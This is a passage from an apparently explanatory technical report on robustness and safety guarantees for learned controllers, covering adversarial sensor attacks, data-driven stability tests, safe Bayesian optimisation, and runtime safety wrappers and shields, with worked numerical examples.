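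Nobody has such a proof for the walking robots, and their chaos can be harmful. In one simulated run of the 2026 study, the diverging motion made the SAC-controlled humanoid fall. The exponent describes only how very small differences grow, so it does not distinguish a fall from a harmless change in the timing of a step. A low exponent also does not mean that a policy works. The PPO humanoids had exponents of about 0.01 but earned fewer than 90 of 1,000 possible points. To judge safety, an engineer needs to know which states the motion can reach and whether any of them violates a constraint.

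Gait researchers use exponents as a graded measure rather than a pass/fail test. *Control of Powered Ankle-Foot Prostheses on Compliant Terrain* (2025), a study of people walking with a prosthesis, calculates one exponent for the first stride after a small deviation and another for strides four to ten. The first-stride exponent is more relevant to stumbling.

Even harmless chaos makes testing and accident investigation harder. One successful run is weak evidence about the next, because the next will start from a slightly different state. After an incident, an investigator can replay a frozen policy's commands, but a simulation restarted from an approximate state will soon diverge from what happened.

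### Sensor faults and delays

A policy that handles random noise well may still perform poorly when the error is steady. *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025) tested a learned controller with faulty gyroscopes, the sensors that measure rotation. The controller handled random noise of 0.1° per second but performed poorly when the gyroscope had an error that stayed constant within each run and differed between runs. It tolerated drift only when the researchers reduced the parameter for the drift's strength to 0.0001° per second. The noise and drift values are not directly comparable, since drift accumulates, but the pattern matches the one-state example.

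In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026), policies trained for one sensor layout performed poorly when the sensors were slightly displaced, even though the sensors were not faulty. Training a single policy on many layouts, with the sensor positions as an extra input, allowed it to adjust.

The size of a measurement error is a poor guide to the damage it does. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the camera images of a robot policy that had learned to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur changed the images by 13% and cut the policy's performance to a third of normal, while a change in brightness that altered the images seven times as much had almost no effect.

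Delay is particularly damaging for machines that must keep their balance. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two policies for a four-legged robot, neither trained with delay. In its simulations, the livelier policy reached more difficult terrain but had no foot on the ground about a quarter of the time. An extra delay of 20 milliseconds raised its velocity error from 0.17 to 0.47, and in one run the robot tipped over after about five seconds. The calmer policy's error rose only from 0.19 to 0.26. An engineer who chose by simulator performance without the extra delay would have picked the policy that tolerated delay less well.

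In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real robot arm moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, of which the network's calculation took about 5. When the researchers raised the calculation time to 60 milliseconds, the arm became jittery and performed substantially worse. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) treats delay as missing information, since an old measurement does not fully describe the current state. A policy can partly estimate what has happened since the measurement if it also receives its own recent commands and was trained with realistic delays.

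### Deliberately falsified measurements

An attacker can choose the most damaging sequence of errors, which random faults rarely produce. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested a walking controller that had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition held underground. They trained a second network to topple the robot by distorting its estimate of its own orientation and altering its velocity commands, within realistic limits. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and on the real machine, when the orientation errors could reach 3°, but it stayed upright when they were limited to 2°.

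The robot's own orientation estimate was wrong by almost 3° at times during ordinary indoor walking. But those errors did not follow the damaging sequence, and the second network could not topple the robot by changing only the orientation or only the commands.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find such sequences. On a simpler walking policy, standard push tests with forces of up to 100 newtons caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a network trained to choose the pushes made the robot fall every time. Three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics made it fall within the five minutes each was given. The same method also toppled a simulated robot under model predictive control, which plans the robot's movements from equations of motion, so the problem is not limited to learned policies.

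Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, ran a comparable test on a simulated electricity network with 123 connection points. Once an hour, the policy adjusted batteries, solar inverters and other equipment to keep every voltage within 5% of its nominal value. Over 50 simulated days with correct readings, it allowed 650 violations. Falsifying the readings with a quick calculation raised this to 3,000, and a more thorough search for harmful readings raised it to 5,437. However, the thorough search lowered the reward less than the quick calculation did, so an operator who watched only the reward would have thought it milder.

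In some plants, false readings change almost every action and still do little harm. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, falsified the readings given to a policy that charged and discharged a building's battery. Small distortions changed about 99% of its actions, but electricity use rose only from 88% to between 91% and 93% of what the building would use without the controller. Many of the new actions differed only slightly from the old ones, and a poor action does not make a battery unstable. Distortions aimed at the worst possible action raised electricity use to 3.27 times the level without the controller, but they shifted temperature readings by several degrees, which an operator could easily notice.

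A more selective method used much smaller distortions to switch charging to discharging and vice versa. It raised consumption to 1.24 for a policy with continuous actions, but only to 0.96 for one limited to 20 charging levels. Restricting the available actions therefore gave some protection but made control coarser.

### Smoother policies

A common defence is to penalise abrupt actions during training. The simplest form applies the same limit to the policy's sensitivity in every state, but this also prevents the sharp reactions that some states require. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between smoothness and expressiveness. In the comparison by Ahn and colleagues, one method of limiting sensitivity reduced a simulated walker's return by a third, from 3,510 to 2,344.

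Ahn and colleagues' own method penalises only the difference between actions at successive states. The penalty starts at zero and grows steadily through training, so that the policy learns the task first. The method made the actions smoother and raised the average return on all five tasks, with both algorithms they tried. The penalty also makes the policy less sensitive to noise. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty draws both of their actions towards the action taken in that next state, and so towards each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the penalty. They assume that nearby states usually share next states, and their experiments support this.

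Smoothing reduces the effect of noise that changes quickly, but not the effect of a constant error. If smoothing lowers the gain on an unstable plant, the lasting shift caused by a constant error can grow, as it did in the table of gains. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) trained policies to produce simple, repetitive action sequences. These policies lost less performance than others under small measurement noise, but the advantage did not extend to larger noise.

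### Training against an adversary

Engineers can also expose the policy to harmful errors during training. Shi and colleagues trained their walking controller further in simulation, where each run had a 5% chance of including the network that had toppled it. A newly trained adversary then failed to topple the improved controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The average tracking error changed by less than 0.01 m/s. They warn that too many such runs make a policy over-cautious, and that the method does not guarantee finding every weakness. In an earlier experiment, they had trained a policy to withstand pushes from one side, and the next adversary toppled it by pushing from the other.

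On the simulated electricity network, adversarial training reduced the violations under falsified readings to zero. It also improved the reward with correct readings, which suggests that ordinary training had left room for improvement. The drawback was equipment switching, which occurred 8.7 times an hour under the quick falsification method and 6.2 times under the thorough one. The protection also depended on the errors used in training, since a policy trained only against the quick method still allowed 257 violations when Chung and Zhang tested it with the thorough one.

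Chen and colleagues found the same limit across a much wider range of methods. They compared 14 robust training methods with 6 standard ones under 220 kinds of change to the sensors, actions, timing or physics. On a normalised score, the robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe. Methods did not reliably do best under the change they were designed for. When several changes occurred together, even the strongest methods fell below half their normal score.

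A policy with a robust score can also violate its constraints. On a drawer-opening task, two methods both achieved 99.6% performance, but one kept within its budget for joint-limit violations in 84% of runs and the other in none.

### Checking the measurements

The remaining defence is to check whether the measurements are plausible, without changing the policy. A state estimator uses a model to predict the next measurement, then corrects its estimate by part of the residual, which is the difference between the prediction and the actual reading. A large residual can trigger an alarm.

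Suppose the one-state plant has an estimator that corrects by half of each residual, the policy uses the estimate with a gain of 0.218, and the alarm sounds at a residual of 0.5. A sensor error that jumps to 1 produces a residual of 1 and triggers the alarm. If the error instead rises slowly to 1, the plant follows it and the residual never exceeds about 0.22, even though x ends up 2.05 from the operating point. If the error keeps growing, the alarm sounds only when it reaches about 2.3, when x is 4.6 from the operating point. A lower threshold would catch the error earlier but cause more false alarms from ordinary noise.

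Experiments show the same weakness. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), one AI agent wrote attacks on a simulated humanoid robot and another wrote checks on the robot's messages and sensor readings. The checks did not disrupt normal operation, since all eight defended missions succeeded when there was no attack. But they saved only 11 of 90 missions under attacks known to succeed against an undefended robot. The attacks had adapted, and some introduced errors slowly enough to stay below the checks' thresholds.

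Comparing different kinds of sensor makes measurements harder to falsify, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) concludes that detection cannot rely on one kind alone. But even an estimate that combines several sensors can be falsified. The security review *SoK* (2025) describes an attack on satellite positioning that slowly shifted such an estimate of a vehicle's position without triggering any health alarm. A safety wrapper that relies on the same estimate would also check the wrong state.

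## What can be guaranteed when measurements are the only knowledge of the plant?

To check that a feedback gain stabilises xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + uₖ, an engineer has to know the coefficient 1.1. Without the equation, the engineer has only recordings of how the plant responded to various actions. Even if every recorded value is correct, each recording is finite, and more than one plant could have produced it.

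The data-consistent systems are all the plants in an assumed class that could have produced the recorded measurements. We cannot tell from the measurements which of them is the real plant. A property of the real plant therefore follows from the data only if every data-consistent system has it, and a controller is guaranteed to work only if it works on all of them. Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues built a theory of data-driven control on this principle in *Data informativity* (2019).

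One of their examples has a single measured step. The plant has one state, and the engineer assumes that it is linear:

x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t)

with a and b unknown. The plant starts at x(0) = 0, the engineer applies u(0) = 1, and the sensor reports x(1) = 1. Since the state was zero, a had no influence on the result. The measurement therefore gives b = 1 and leaves a completely open, so every plant x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) fits the data.

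With the feedback u = −Kx, the closed-loop factor is a − K, which must lie between −1 and 1 for stability. K must therefore lie between 0 and 2 if a = 1, and between −2 and 0 if a = −1. No gain meets both requirements, although an engineer who knew a could easily stabilize either plant.

A controller that keeps learning could do better, because one more measurement from a nonzero state would reveal a. But if a is 1,000 and the controller takes no action during that measurement, the state moves from 1 to 1,000 before the controller can respond.

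### How noise limits the guarantee

Now add a disturbance w that never exceeds a known bound ε, so that x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t). The engineer runs two experiments. Starting from x = 0 with u = 1, the next state is 1. Starting from x = 1 with u = 0, it is 1.5. The data-consistent systems are then those with

1 − ε ≤ b ≤ 1 + ε and 1.5 − ε ≤ a ≤ 1.5 + ε

A gain K must keep a − bK between −1 and 1 for all of them. The two extreme cases combine the largest a with the smallest b, and the smallest a with the largest b:

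(1.5 + ε) − (1 − ε)K < 1

(1.5 − ε) − (1 + ε)K > −1

Solving both for K gives

(0.5 + ε)/(1 − ε) < K < (2.5 − ε)/(1 + ε)

and this range contains a gain only if ε is below 0.4.

| Noise bound ε | K must exceed | K must stay below | Largest size of a − bK at K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 2.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.25 |

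With ε = 0.2, a gain of 1.5 at least halves the deviation at every step, apart from the new disturbance, whichever plant is the real one. With ε = 0.5, no single gain stabilises every possible plant, because the plant with a = 2 and b = 0.5 needs a gain above 2, while the plant with a = 1 and b = 1.5 needs one below 1.33. The real plant may well be stable under a gain of 1.5, but these two experiments are not enough to prove it.

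Guaranteeing that a constraint is met requires better data than guaranteeing stability. Suppose x must stay between −1 and 1. With a gain of 1.5, the worst next state from the edge of this range is 2.5ε + ε = 3.5ε, which is within the limit only if ε is at most about 0.286. If ε is 0.35, the closed loop is provably stable, but x may still cross the limit.

Stronger experiments reduce the uncertainty. With an input of 10 instead of 1, the same noise leaves b uncertain by only ε/10. Measuring a with the same accuracy would require releasing the plant from x = 10, which the constraint may forbid.

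### When a recording is enough

Van Waarde and colleagues call data informative for stabilization if a single feedback stabilizes every data-consistent system. Informative data need not identify the plant. In another of their examples, an unstable plant with two states moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then to (−0.25, 1), with the action −1 at both steps. Infinitely many linear plants fit these numbers, but the feedback

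u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂

stabilizes all of them. It gives the action −1 in both recorded starting states, so the recording already contains the result. Any other state is a weighted sum of those two, and because the plant is linear, the next state is the same weighted sum of the recorded next states. The recording therefore fixes the behaviour of the closed loop, whose deviations shrink by about 13% a step in the long run, without fixing the equations of the plant.

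The general test uses the same idea. Place the recorded states, actions and next states side by side as the columns of three matrices, X, U and X⁺. With exact data, a stabilizing feedback exists for all data-consistent systems if and only if some matrix V satisfies

XV = I, with every eigenvalue of X⁺V smaller than 1 in size

where I is the identity matrix. The feedback is then u = UVx. The first condition requires the recorded states to cover every direction of the state space. The single-step example fails it because its only starting state is zero. Standard software can search for a suitable V.

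For a plant with n states and m inputs, the test can succeed after n recorded steps, while identifying the plant takes at least n + m steps. But finding the optimal feedback for a quadratic cost requires essentially the same data as identifying the plant.

The same paper has a result for a plant already running under a frozen linear policy. Exact recordings of its states can prove the closed loop stable only if they determine its dynamics uniquely. Even months of uneventful operation may leave some direction of the state space unvisited, and the recordings then cannot prove stability.

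Some prior knowledge can fill such gaps. *Data-Driven Stabilization Using Prior Knowledge on Stabilizability and Controllability* (Shakouri, van Waarde and colleagues, 2025) describes a recording in which the second of two states stays at zero throughout. The data therefore don't rule out that this state would grow if disturbed. The input cannot influence the second state in this example, so if the engineer knows that the plant is stabilizable, meaning that some feedback can stabilize it, then that state must die out on its own. The feedback u = −x₁ is then guaranteed to stabilize the plant.

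Knowing that the plant is controllable, meaning that its inputs can steer it to any state, does not make it easier to find a stabilizing gain from measurements. Shakouri and colleagues prove that a gain that stabilizes all the controllable systems consistent with the data also stabilizes the uncontrollable systems that also fit the data.

Real recordings contain noise, so the engineer must assume a bound on it, as in the two experiments above. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) reviews tests for linear plants whose noise satisfies a known quadratic bound. Most such tests treat the plant as moving in discrete steps, but *Data-Driven Control of Continuous-Time Systems* (Wakaiki, 2025) derives tests for plants that move continuously. These tests don't require measuring how fast the state changes, which is hard to do accurately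 with noisy sensors.

### Predicting from the recording itself

For linear plants, recorded data can replace the model in a controller that plans ahead. Suppose an engineer has recorded two steps of the plant xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + uₖ without knowing its equation. The plant moved from state 1 to 1.1 with action 0, and from state 0 to 1 with action 1. To predict the next state from state 2 with action −3, the engineer doubles the first step and subtracts three times the second, which gives 2.2 − 3 = −0.8, the same answer as the equation.

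Willems' fundamental lemma extends this to trajectories, and to plants whose full state isn't measured. If a linear plant is controllable and the recorded input varied enough, every possible trajectory of L steps is a weighted sum of L-step windows from a single recording, and every such sum is a possible trajectory. The input varied enough if no fixed linear relation holds between L + n successive inputs throughout the recording, where n is the number of states. A constant input fails this condition because each value equals the one before.

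Data-driven predictive control uses the lemma in place of a model. At each step, the controller finds weights that make the combined recorded windows match the last few measurements. It selects the weights that minimise the objective function while keeping the predicted future within the constraints. It then applies the first planned action, takes a new measurement and repeats the calculation.

Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated car that must drive to a target using only position measurements. The controller matches the last 4 measurements and plans 20 steps ahead. The lemma then requires 2 × (20 + 4 + 2) − 1 = 51 recorded samples for a plant with two states and one input. On flat ground, where the car's dynamics are linear, the controller with 51 samples behaved the same as a predictive controller with the exact model. The calculation had no solution with far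 fewer samples, and using more than 51 did not improve the results.

On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, the controller needed more data and still stopped short of the target. In these conditions, combining recorded windows no longer gives exact predictions, so the designer has to allow small mismatches and penalize them, and performance depends on the choice of penalties. Designers can still prove stability and constraint satisfaction for linear plants with bounded noise, usually by adding a condition on where each plan ends or by using a sufficiently long planning horizon.

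### Nonlinear plants need a limit on how fast they vary

A linear plant behaves in proportion everywhere, so a few measurements determine its behaviour far away. A nonlinear plant can do anything between two measured states. Take the plant

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ) + uₖ

and suppose that exact measurements give f(−1) = −1.1, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1.1. The function f(x) = 1.1x fits, but so does one that jumps to 50 at x = 0.5. However many measurements the engineer adds, such a jump could lie between two of them.

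A common way to exclude jumps is to assume a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast f can vary:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′| for all x and x′

Suppose the engineer knows that L = 1.5. Then, for x between 1 and 3, f(x) lies within 1.5(x − 1) of 1.1. The action u = −1.1 brings the next state to within 1.5(x − 1) of the operating point, which is closer than x was. The same reasoning works for negative x. Near the operating point, the three measurements are too coarse to prove convergence, but the state provably ends up within 0.2 of it if the action always cancels the midpoint of the range in which f(x) can lie.

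States between −3 and 3 are therefore safe, so the engineer can measure f at 2.5 and −2.5 without risk. These measurements extend the safe range to all states between −7.5 and 7.5. The engineer can explore the plant step by step in this way, keeping each experiment within the region that earlier experiments have shown to be safe.

These results all depend on L. If f can vary at a rate of 2.5, the original three measurements justify a safe range only up to 1.67. A plant that starts at 2 under the action −1.1 could then move to 2.5, then to 3.75, and continue to diverge. The three measurements would be the same whether L was 1.5 or 2.5. They show that L is at least 1.1, but no finite set of measurements can show that it is at most 1.5.

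### A safe region that grows with the data

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents a reinforcement learning algorithm based on this kind of exploration. The algorithm treats the plant as a known approximate model plus an unknown error, which it learns with a Gaussian process. This statistical model predicts a function's value at any point, with a standard deviation that is small near the data and larger far from them. The designer chooses a function, called the kernel, that specifies how closely the values at two points are related.

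The algorithm starts with a policy that stabilizes the plant in a small region, a Lyapunov function v, Lipschitz bounds for the plant and the policy, and a number β. This number must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within β standard deviations of the prediction for all states and actions at once.

Each round has four steps.

1. The algorithm adjusts the policy to reduce the expected cost, with a penalty on actions that might fail to reduce v.
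2. It finds the largest region {v ≤ c} in which v falls at every step, even in the worst case that the model's uncertainty permits. It checks this on a grid of states and requires an extra margin at each grid point, so that the result also holds between the points.
3. Among the experiments whose next state is sure to remain inside the region, it selects the one with the most uncertain outcome.
4. It runs that experiment on the plant and updates the Gaussian process.

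Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the computed region always lies inside the true region of attraction, the set of states from which the plant returns to its operating point. They also prove that exploration never leaves the true region in an idealized version of the algorithm. After a finite number of measurements, this version has explored everything it could have explored safely if it had known the plant to a chosen accuracy from the start.

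They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The approximate model had too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy was safe only in a small region. The new policy was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region was much larger and still lay inside the true one. Control had improved considerably, and the pendulum had never fallen.

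The Lyapunov function was the policy's estimated cost. As an earlier section showed, discounting can prevent such a function from decreasing along the plant's path. The algorithm checks for this decrease directly, so an unsuitable function makes the computed region smaller instead of producing a false guarantee.

In the pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 because its theoretical value made learning slow. The confidence level then applies to each state separately rather than to all states together, so the theorem does not cover the experiment. The grid also limits the method to plants with few state variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, while the 12 variables of a typical drone model would need 10²⁴.

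Predictive control needs no grid over all states because it checks only the planned path. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) uses a statistical model to compute regions that contain the future states with high probability. The controller accepts a plan only if these regions satisfy the constraints and the last one lies in a set known to be safe. The paper tests the method on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole. Some safety wrappers check a policy's actions against learned models in the same way.

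### Can anyone check the smoothness bound?

Berkenkamp and colleagues derive β from an assumption about the unknown part of the plant:

β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here s is the noise level and γ measures how informative the data can be about functions of the assumed type. B is an upper bound on the unknown function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions built from the kernel. This norm roughly measures how strongly a function varies by the standards of that kernel. If B is too small, the intervals around the predictions are too narrow and the guarantee is false.

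*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines this assumption in SafeOpt, a related algorithm that tunes a controller's settings by experiment and tries a new setting only if its predicted performance is safely above a threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies this approach to robots, bases its safety theorem on the same kind of bound. Mathematicians understand the RKHS norm well, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical bound on it from realistic engineering knowledge. All the implementations they know of use a fixed β, such as 2, 3 or 4, instead.

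The consequences were measured on a test function generated to have a norm of 10. Each version of SafeOpt ran 10,000 times from random safe starting points.

| How the algorithm set β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the theory, with the true norm | 0 |
| From the theory, with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The theory guaranteed a failure probability of at most 1%, or about 100 runs. With the true norm, β is always above 10, so the usual value of 2 makes the intervals less than a fifth as wide as the theory requires. These failure rates are for one test function and would differ on other problems. In a separate test on 100 functions, intervals with β = 2 failed to contain the function in 27% of data sets on average, but the rate varied greatly between functions.

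If engineers choose a very large bound, the intervals become so wide that no new setting looks safe, and the algorithm stops exploring. They also have no reference for judging how large the bound must be.

The choice of kernel is a further assumption. In an example by Schoellig and colleagues, two statistical models learn the height of a bumpy road from measurements with a gap in the middle. A model with the correct periodic pattern predicts the road well even across the gap. With the wrong pattern or kernel settings, the predictions are wrong and the models underestimate the uncertainty.

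Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety only on a Lipschitz bound L and a noise bound E, both of which have a physical meaning. If a tested setting has a measured performance y, then every setting at distance d is safe as long as

y − E − Ld ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold. With y = 5, E = 1, L = 2 and h = 0, all settings up to a distance of 2 are safe. The guarantee is certain and not merely probable, and it holds whatever the Gaussian process predicts. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to try next, so a poor model makes the search slower but not unsafe. The drawback is that the proof that SafeOpt eventually finds the best reachable setting no longer applies.

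An engineer still has to know L. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating it from data when no violation is acceptable, because the experiments would themselves have to be safe. In their SafeOpt runs, they calculated L from the test function and added 10%, but this calculation is impossible when the plant is unknown. On a real machine, the bound has to come from physical limits, such as the largest force a motor can produce.

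Others try to estimate the RKHS norm from data instead. *PACSBO* (2024) treats the norm as a local quantity, so that the algorithm can explore faster where the function is smooth. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) add statistical guarantees for the estimate and prove that the resulting algorithm is safe. When they used it to tune reinforcement learning policies in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, it was safer than earlier methods and performed better.

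These methods remove the need to guess a bound on the norm, but they still rely on an assumption. As with L, measurements at a finite number of points can establish a lower bound on the norm but not an upper bound, so a statistical guarantee for an upper bound must assume something about how the function behaves where nobody has measured it. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot be assured safe in practice while their safety depends on a numerical bound on this norm. An estimated bound may be good enough for a laboratory pendulum, but for a reactor, a bound derived from physics is easier to defend because specialists can examine it without trusting the learning algorithm.

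### Guarantees by method

Schoellig and colleagues compare the main families of learning-based control by what the designer must know in advance and what each family can guarantee. The table below gives a selection.

| Method | Knowledge needed in advance | Possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback computed directly from recordings | Linear plant, or known nonlinear terms | Stability, also with bounded noise |
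| Data-driven predictive control | Sufficiently long planning horizon, suitable penalties | Stability, robustness, constraint satisfaction |
| Control with a Gaussian-process model | Kernel and noise model | Constraint satisfaction with a stated probability; stability under further conditions |
| Tuning a standard controller by Bayesian optimization | Controller structure, statistical model of performance | Properties inherited from the controller structure |
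| Model-based reinforcement learning | Reward, definition of states and actions | Safety through added certificates, filters or soft constraints |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | Reward, definition of states and actions | None intrinsic |

The methods with the strongest guarantees also assume the most about the plant. Model-free learning needs little prior knowledge and works on plants the other methods cannot handle, but it does not identify which plants are consistent with its data.

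More training does not make up for this. In the example with two experiments and a noise bound of 0.5, suppose a designer builds a simulator with the measured values a = 1.5 and b = 1. Training might produce a gain of 1.5, which removes any deviation in the simulator in one step. A million more trials in the simulator would give the same result. But a plant with a = 2 and b = 0.5 also fits the two experiments, and with this gain its deviations grow by 25% per step.

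"None intrinsic" means that the algorithm itself supplies no guarantee. An engineer can still obtain one, for example from a safety wrapper or a separate proof about the finished policy. If the plant is linear and the training took place on the real machine, the training records contain the states and actions needed for an informativity test, and the engineer can check a linear policy against every system consistent with the data. For a neural network on a nonlinear plant, the engineer also needs bounds on how fast the policy and the plant can vary. The engineer can compute the policy's bound from its weights, but the plant's bound has to come from knowledge that the recordings do not contain.

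## How do safety wrappers override a learned policy?

When a safety wrapper sits between the policy and the plant, a proof that the constraints hold has to cover the wrapper and the plant but not the neural network.

Most wrappers go through the same loop at each time step:

1. The sensors report the state x, and the policy proposes an action u.
2. The wrapper uses a model to predict the plant's next state under that action.
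3. It checks whether a controller could still keep the plant within its constraints from that next state onwards.
4. If so, the wrapper passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise, it adjusts the action or replaces it with a safe one.

If the engineer has a control-invariant set S whose states all satisfy the constraints, the check in step 3 becomes a simple test. The wrapper passes u if

f(x, u, w) is in S for every disturbance w within the assumed bounds

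*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) proves by induction that this keeps the plant safe. The wrapper lets through only actions that keep the plant in S, so the plant is still in S at the next step, and the same argument applies to every later step. The test may reject some safe actions, for example because the engineer could compute only part of the largest possible S, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

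Hobbs and colleagues point out that the policy does not appear in this proof, so engineers do not have to repeat the proof when the policy changes. This removes one difficulty with policies that keep learning. But the wrapper enforces only the constraints. For example, the earlier policy whose deviations grew by 2% a step would drive the plant to the edge of S, and the wrapper would hold the plant there indefinitely.

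### From Simplex to run-time assurance

Safety wrappers predate their use with neural networks. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh et al., 1998) describes a way to install new control software while the plant keeps running, and demonstrates it on a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Co-author Lui Sha set out the general idea in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The architecture switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler high-assurance one. According to Crenshaw (2008), this combines the features of the first with the safety of the second.

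*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the Simplex rule in one line:

u_act = u_des if the next state under u_des is in S, and u_act = u_b otherwise

Here u_des is the action the policy outputs, u_b is the backup controller's action, and u_act is the action applied to the plant. S must be a set in which the backup controller itself can keep the plant, and it can be much smaller than the viability kernel. An overly cautious backup controller therefore restricts the policy, as does a good one if the engineer can prove little about it.

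*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this restriction by using several backup controllers. The wrapper constructs safe regions for the current situation while the plant is running, and can switch between backup controllers during a recovery. It kept the plant safe when the researchers injected faults, and also protected it from a controller trained to imitate examples.

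Safety wrappers are a form of run-time assurance, which can also supervise a human controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

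The designers of that system ranked its requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

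The Simplex design later became the basis for the first ASTM standard on run-time assurance for unmanned aircraft, and a second version allows other kinds of wrapper. Researchers have also extended the idea to driving, where most wrappers check for collisions or departures from the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a wrapper that checks whether, after a command, the car could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

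### A car that accelerates towards a wall

Suppose the driverless car from the first section is 30 m from the wall and moving at 16 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The policy has learned something wrong and requests an acceleration of +2 m/s² at every step. The car's safe set S still consists of the states with d ≥ v²/10, and one step changes the state to

d′ = d − 0.1v − 0.005u,  v′ = v + 0.1u

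The first request would accelerate the car towards the wall, leaving it 28.39 m away at 16.2 m/s. The car could then stop within 26.24 m, so the wrapper allows the request.

The second request would put the car at 26.76 m and 16.4 m/s, with a stopping distance of 26.90 m. The car would have 14 cm too little room, so the wrapper has to intervene. A wrapper that adjusts actions looks for the largest u that satisfies

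28.39 − 1.62 − 0.005u ≥ (16.2 + 0.1u)²/10

and reduces the request to about 1.59 m/s². The car is then exactly on the edge of S, where the only safe action is full braking. The wrapper therefore brakes at 5 m/s² from the third step on, and the car comes to rest 3.3 seconds later, just touching the wall. In practice, the engineer would leave a buffer.

A switching wrapper rejects the second request entirely and brakes at 5 m/s². It does the same with the third, which would have left the car about 7 cm too little room to stop. By the fourth step the car has slowed to 15.2 m/s, and the wrapper allows the same request with 4 mm to spare. After that, it brakes until the car stops. A passenger would feel acceleration, two tenths of a second of hard braking, acceleration again and then hard braking.

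Control engineers call such rapid alternation chattering. Hobbs and colleagues note that it can wear out actuators and make a ride unpleasant. One remedy is a latched wrapper, which keeps the backup controller active until the plant meets a separate release condition. For the car, the release condition could be a speed below 5 m/s.

The car's safe set follows from one formula for stopping distance. For most plants no such formula is known, and the main types of wrapper differ in how they obtain the safe set or avoid needing it.

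### Shields from a formal specification

A shield suits a plant that has a finite number of states or can be simplified to a model that does. The engineer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the pump never starts before the valve is open". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) presents an algorithm that automatically constructs a shield from such a specification and a simplified model of the plant's surroundings.

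*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains shield construction as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. The algorithm starts from the unsafe states and works backwards. In each round, it marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the policy does, the environment can respond with a move to a state already marked. It stops when a round marks no new states.

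A coarse version of the car example shows the procedure. Distance is now measured in whole cells, and the speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step, the policy can raise the speed by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged, and then the car moves. This example has no environment player.

- The first round marks the states in which even braking leads straight to a crash. These are 0 cells from the wall at speed 2 or 3, and 1 cell from it at speed 3.
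- The second round adds 2 cells at speed 3, because braking there leads to 0 cells at speed 2.
- The third round adds nothing, so all remaining states are safe.

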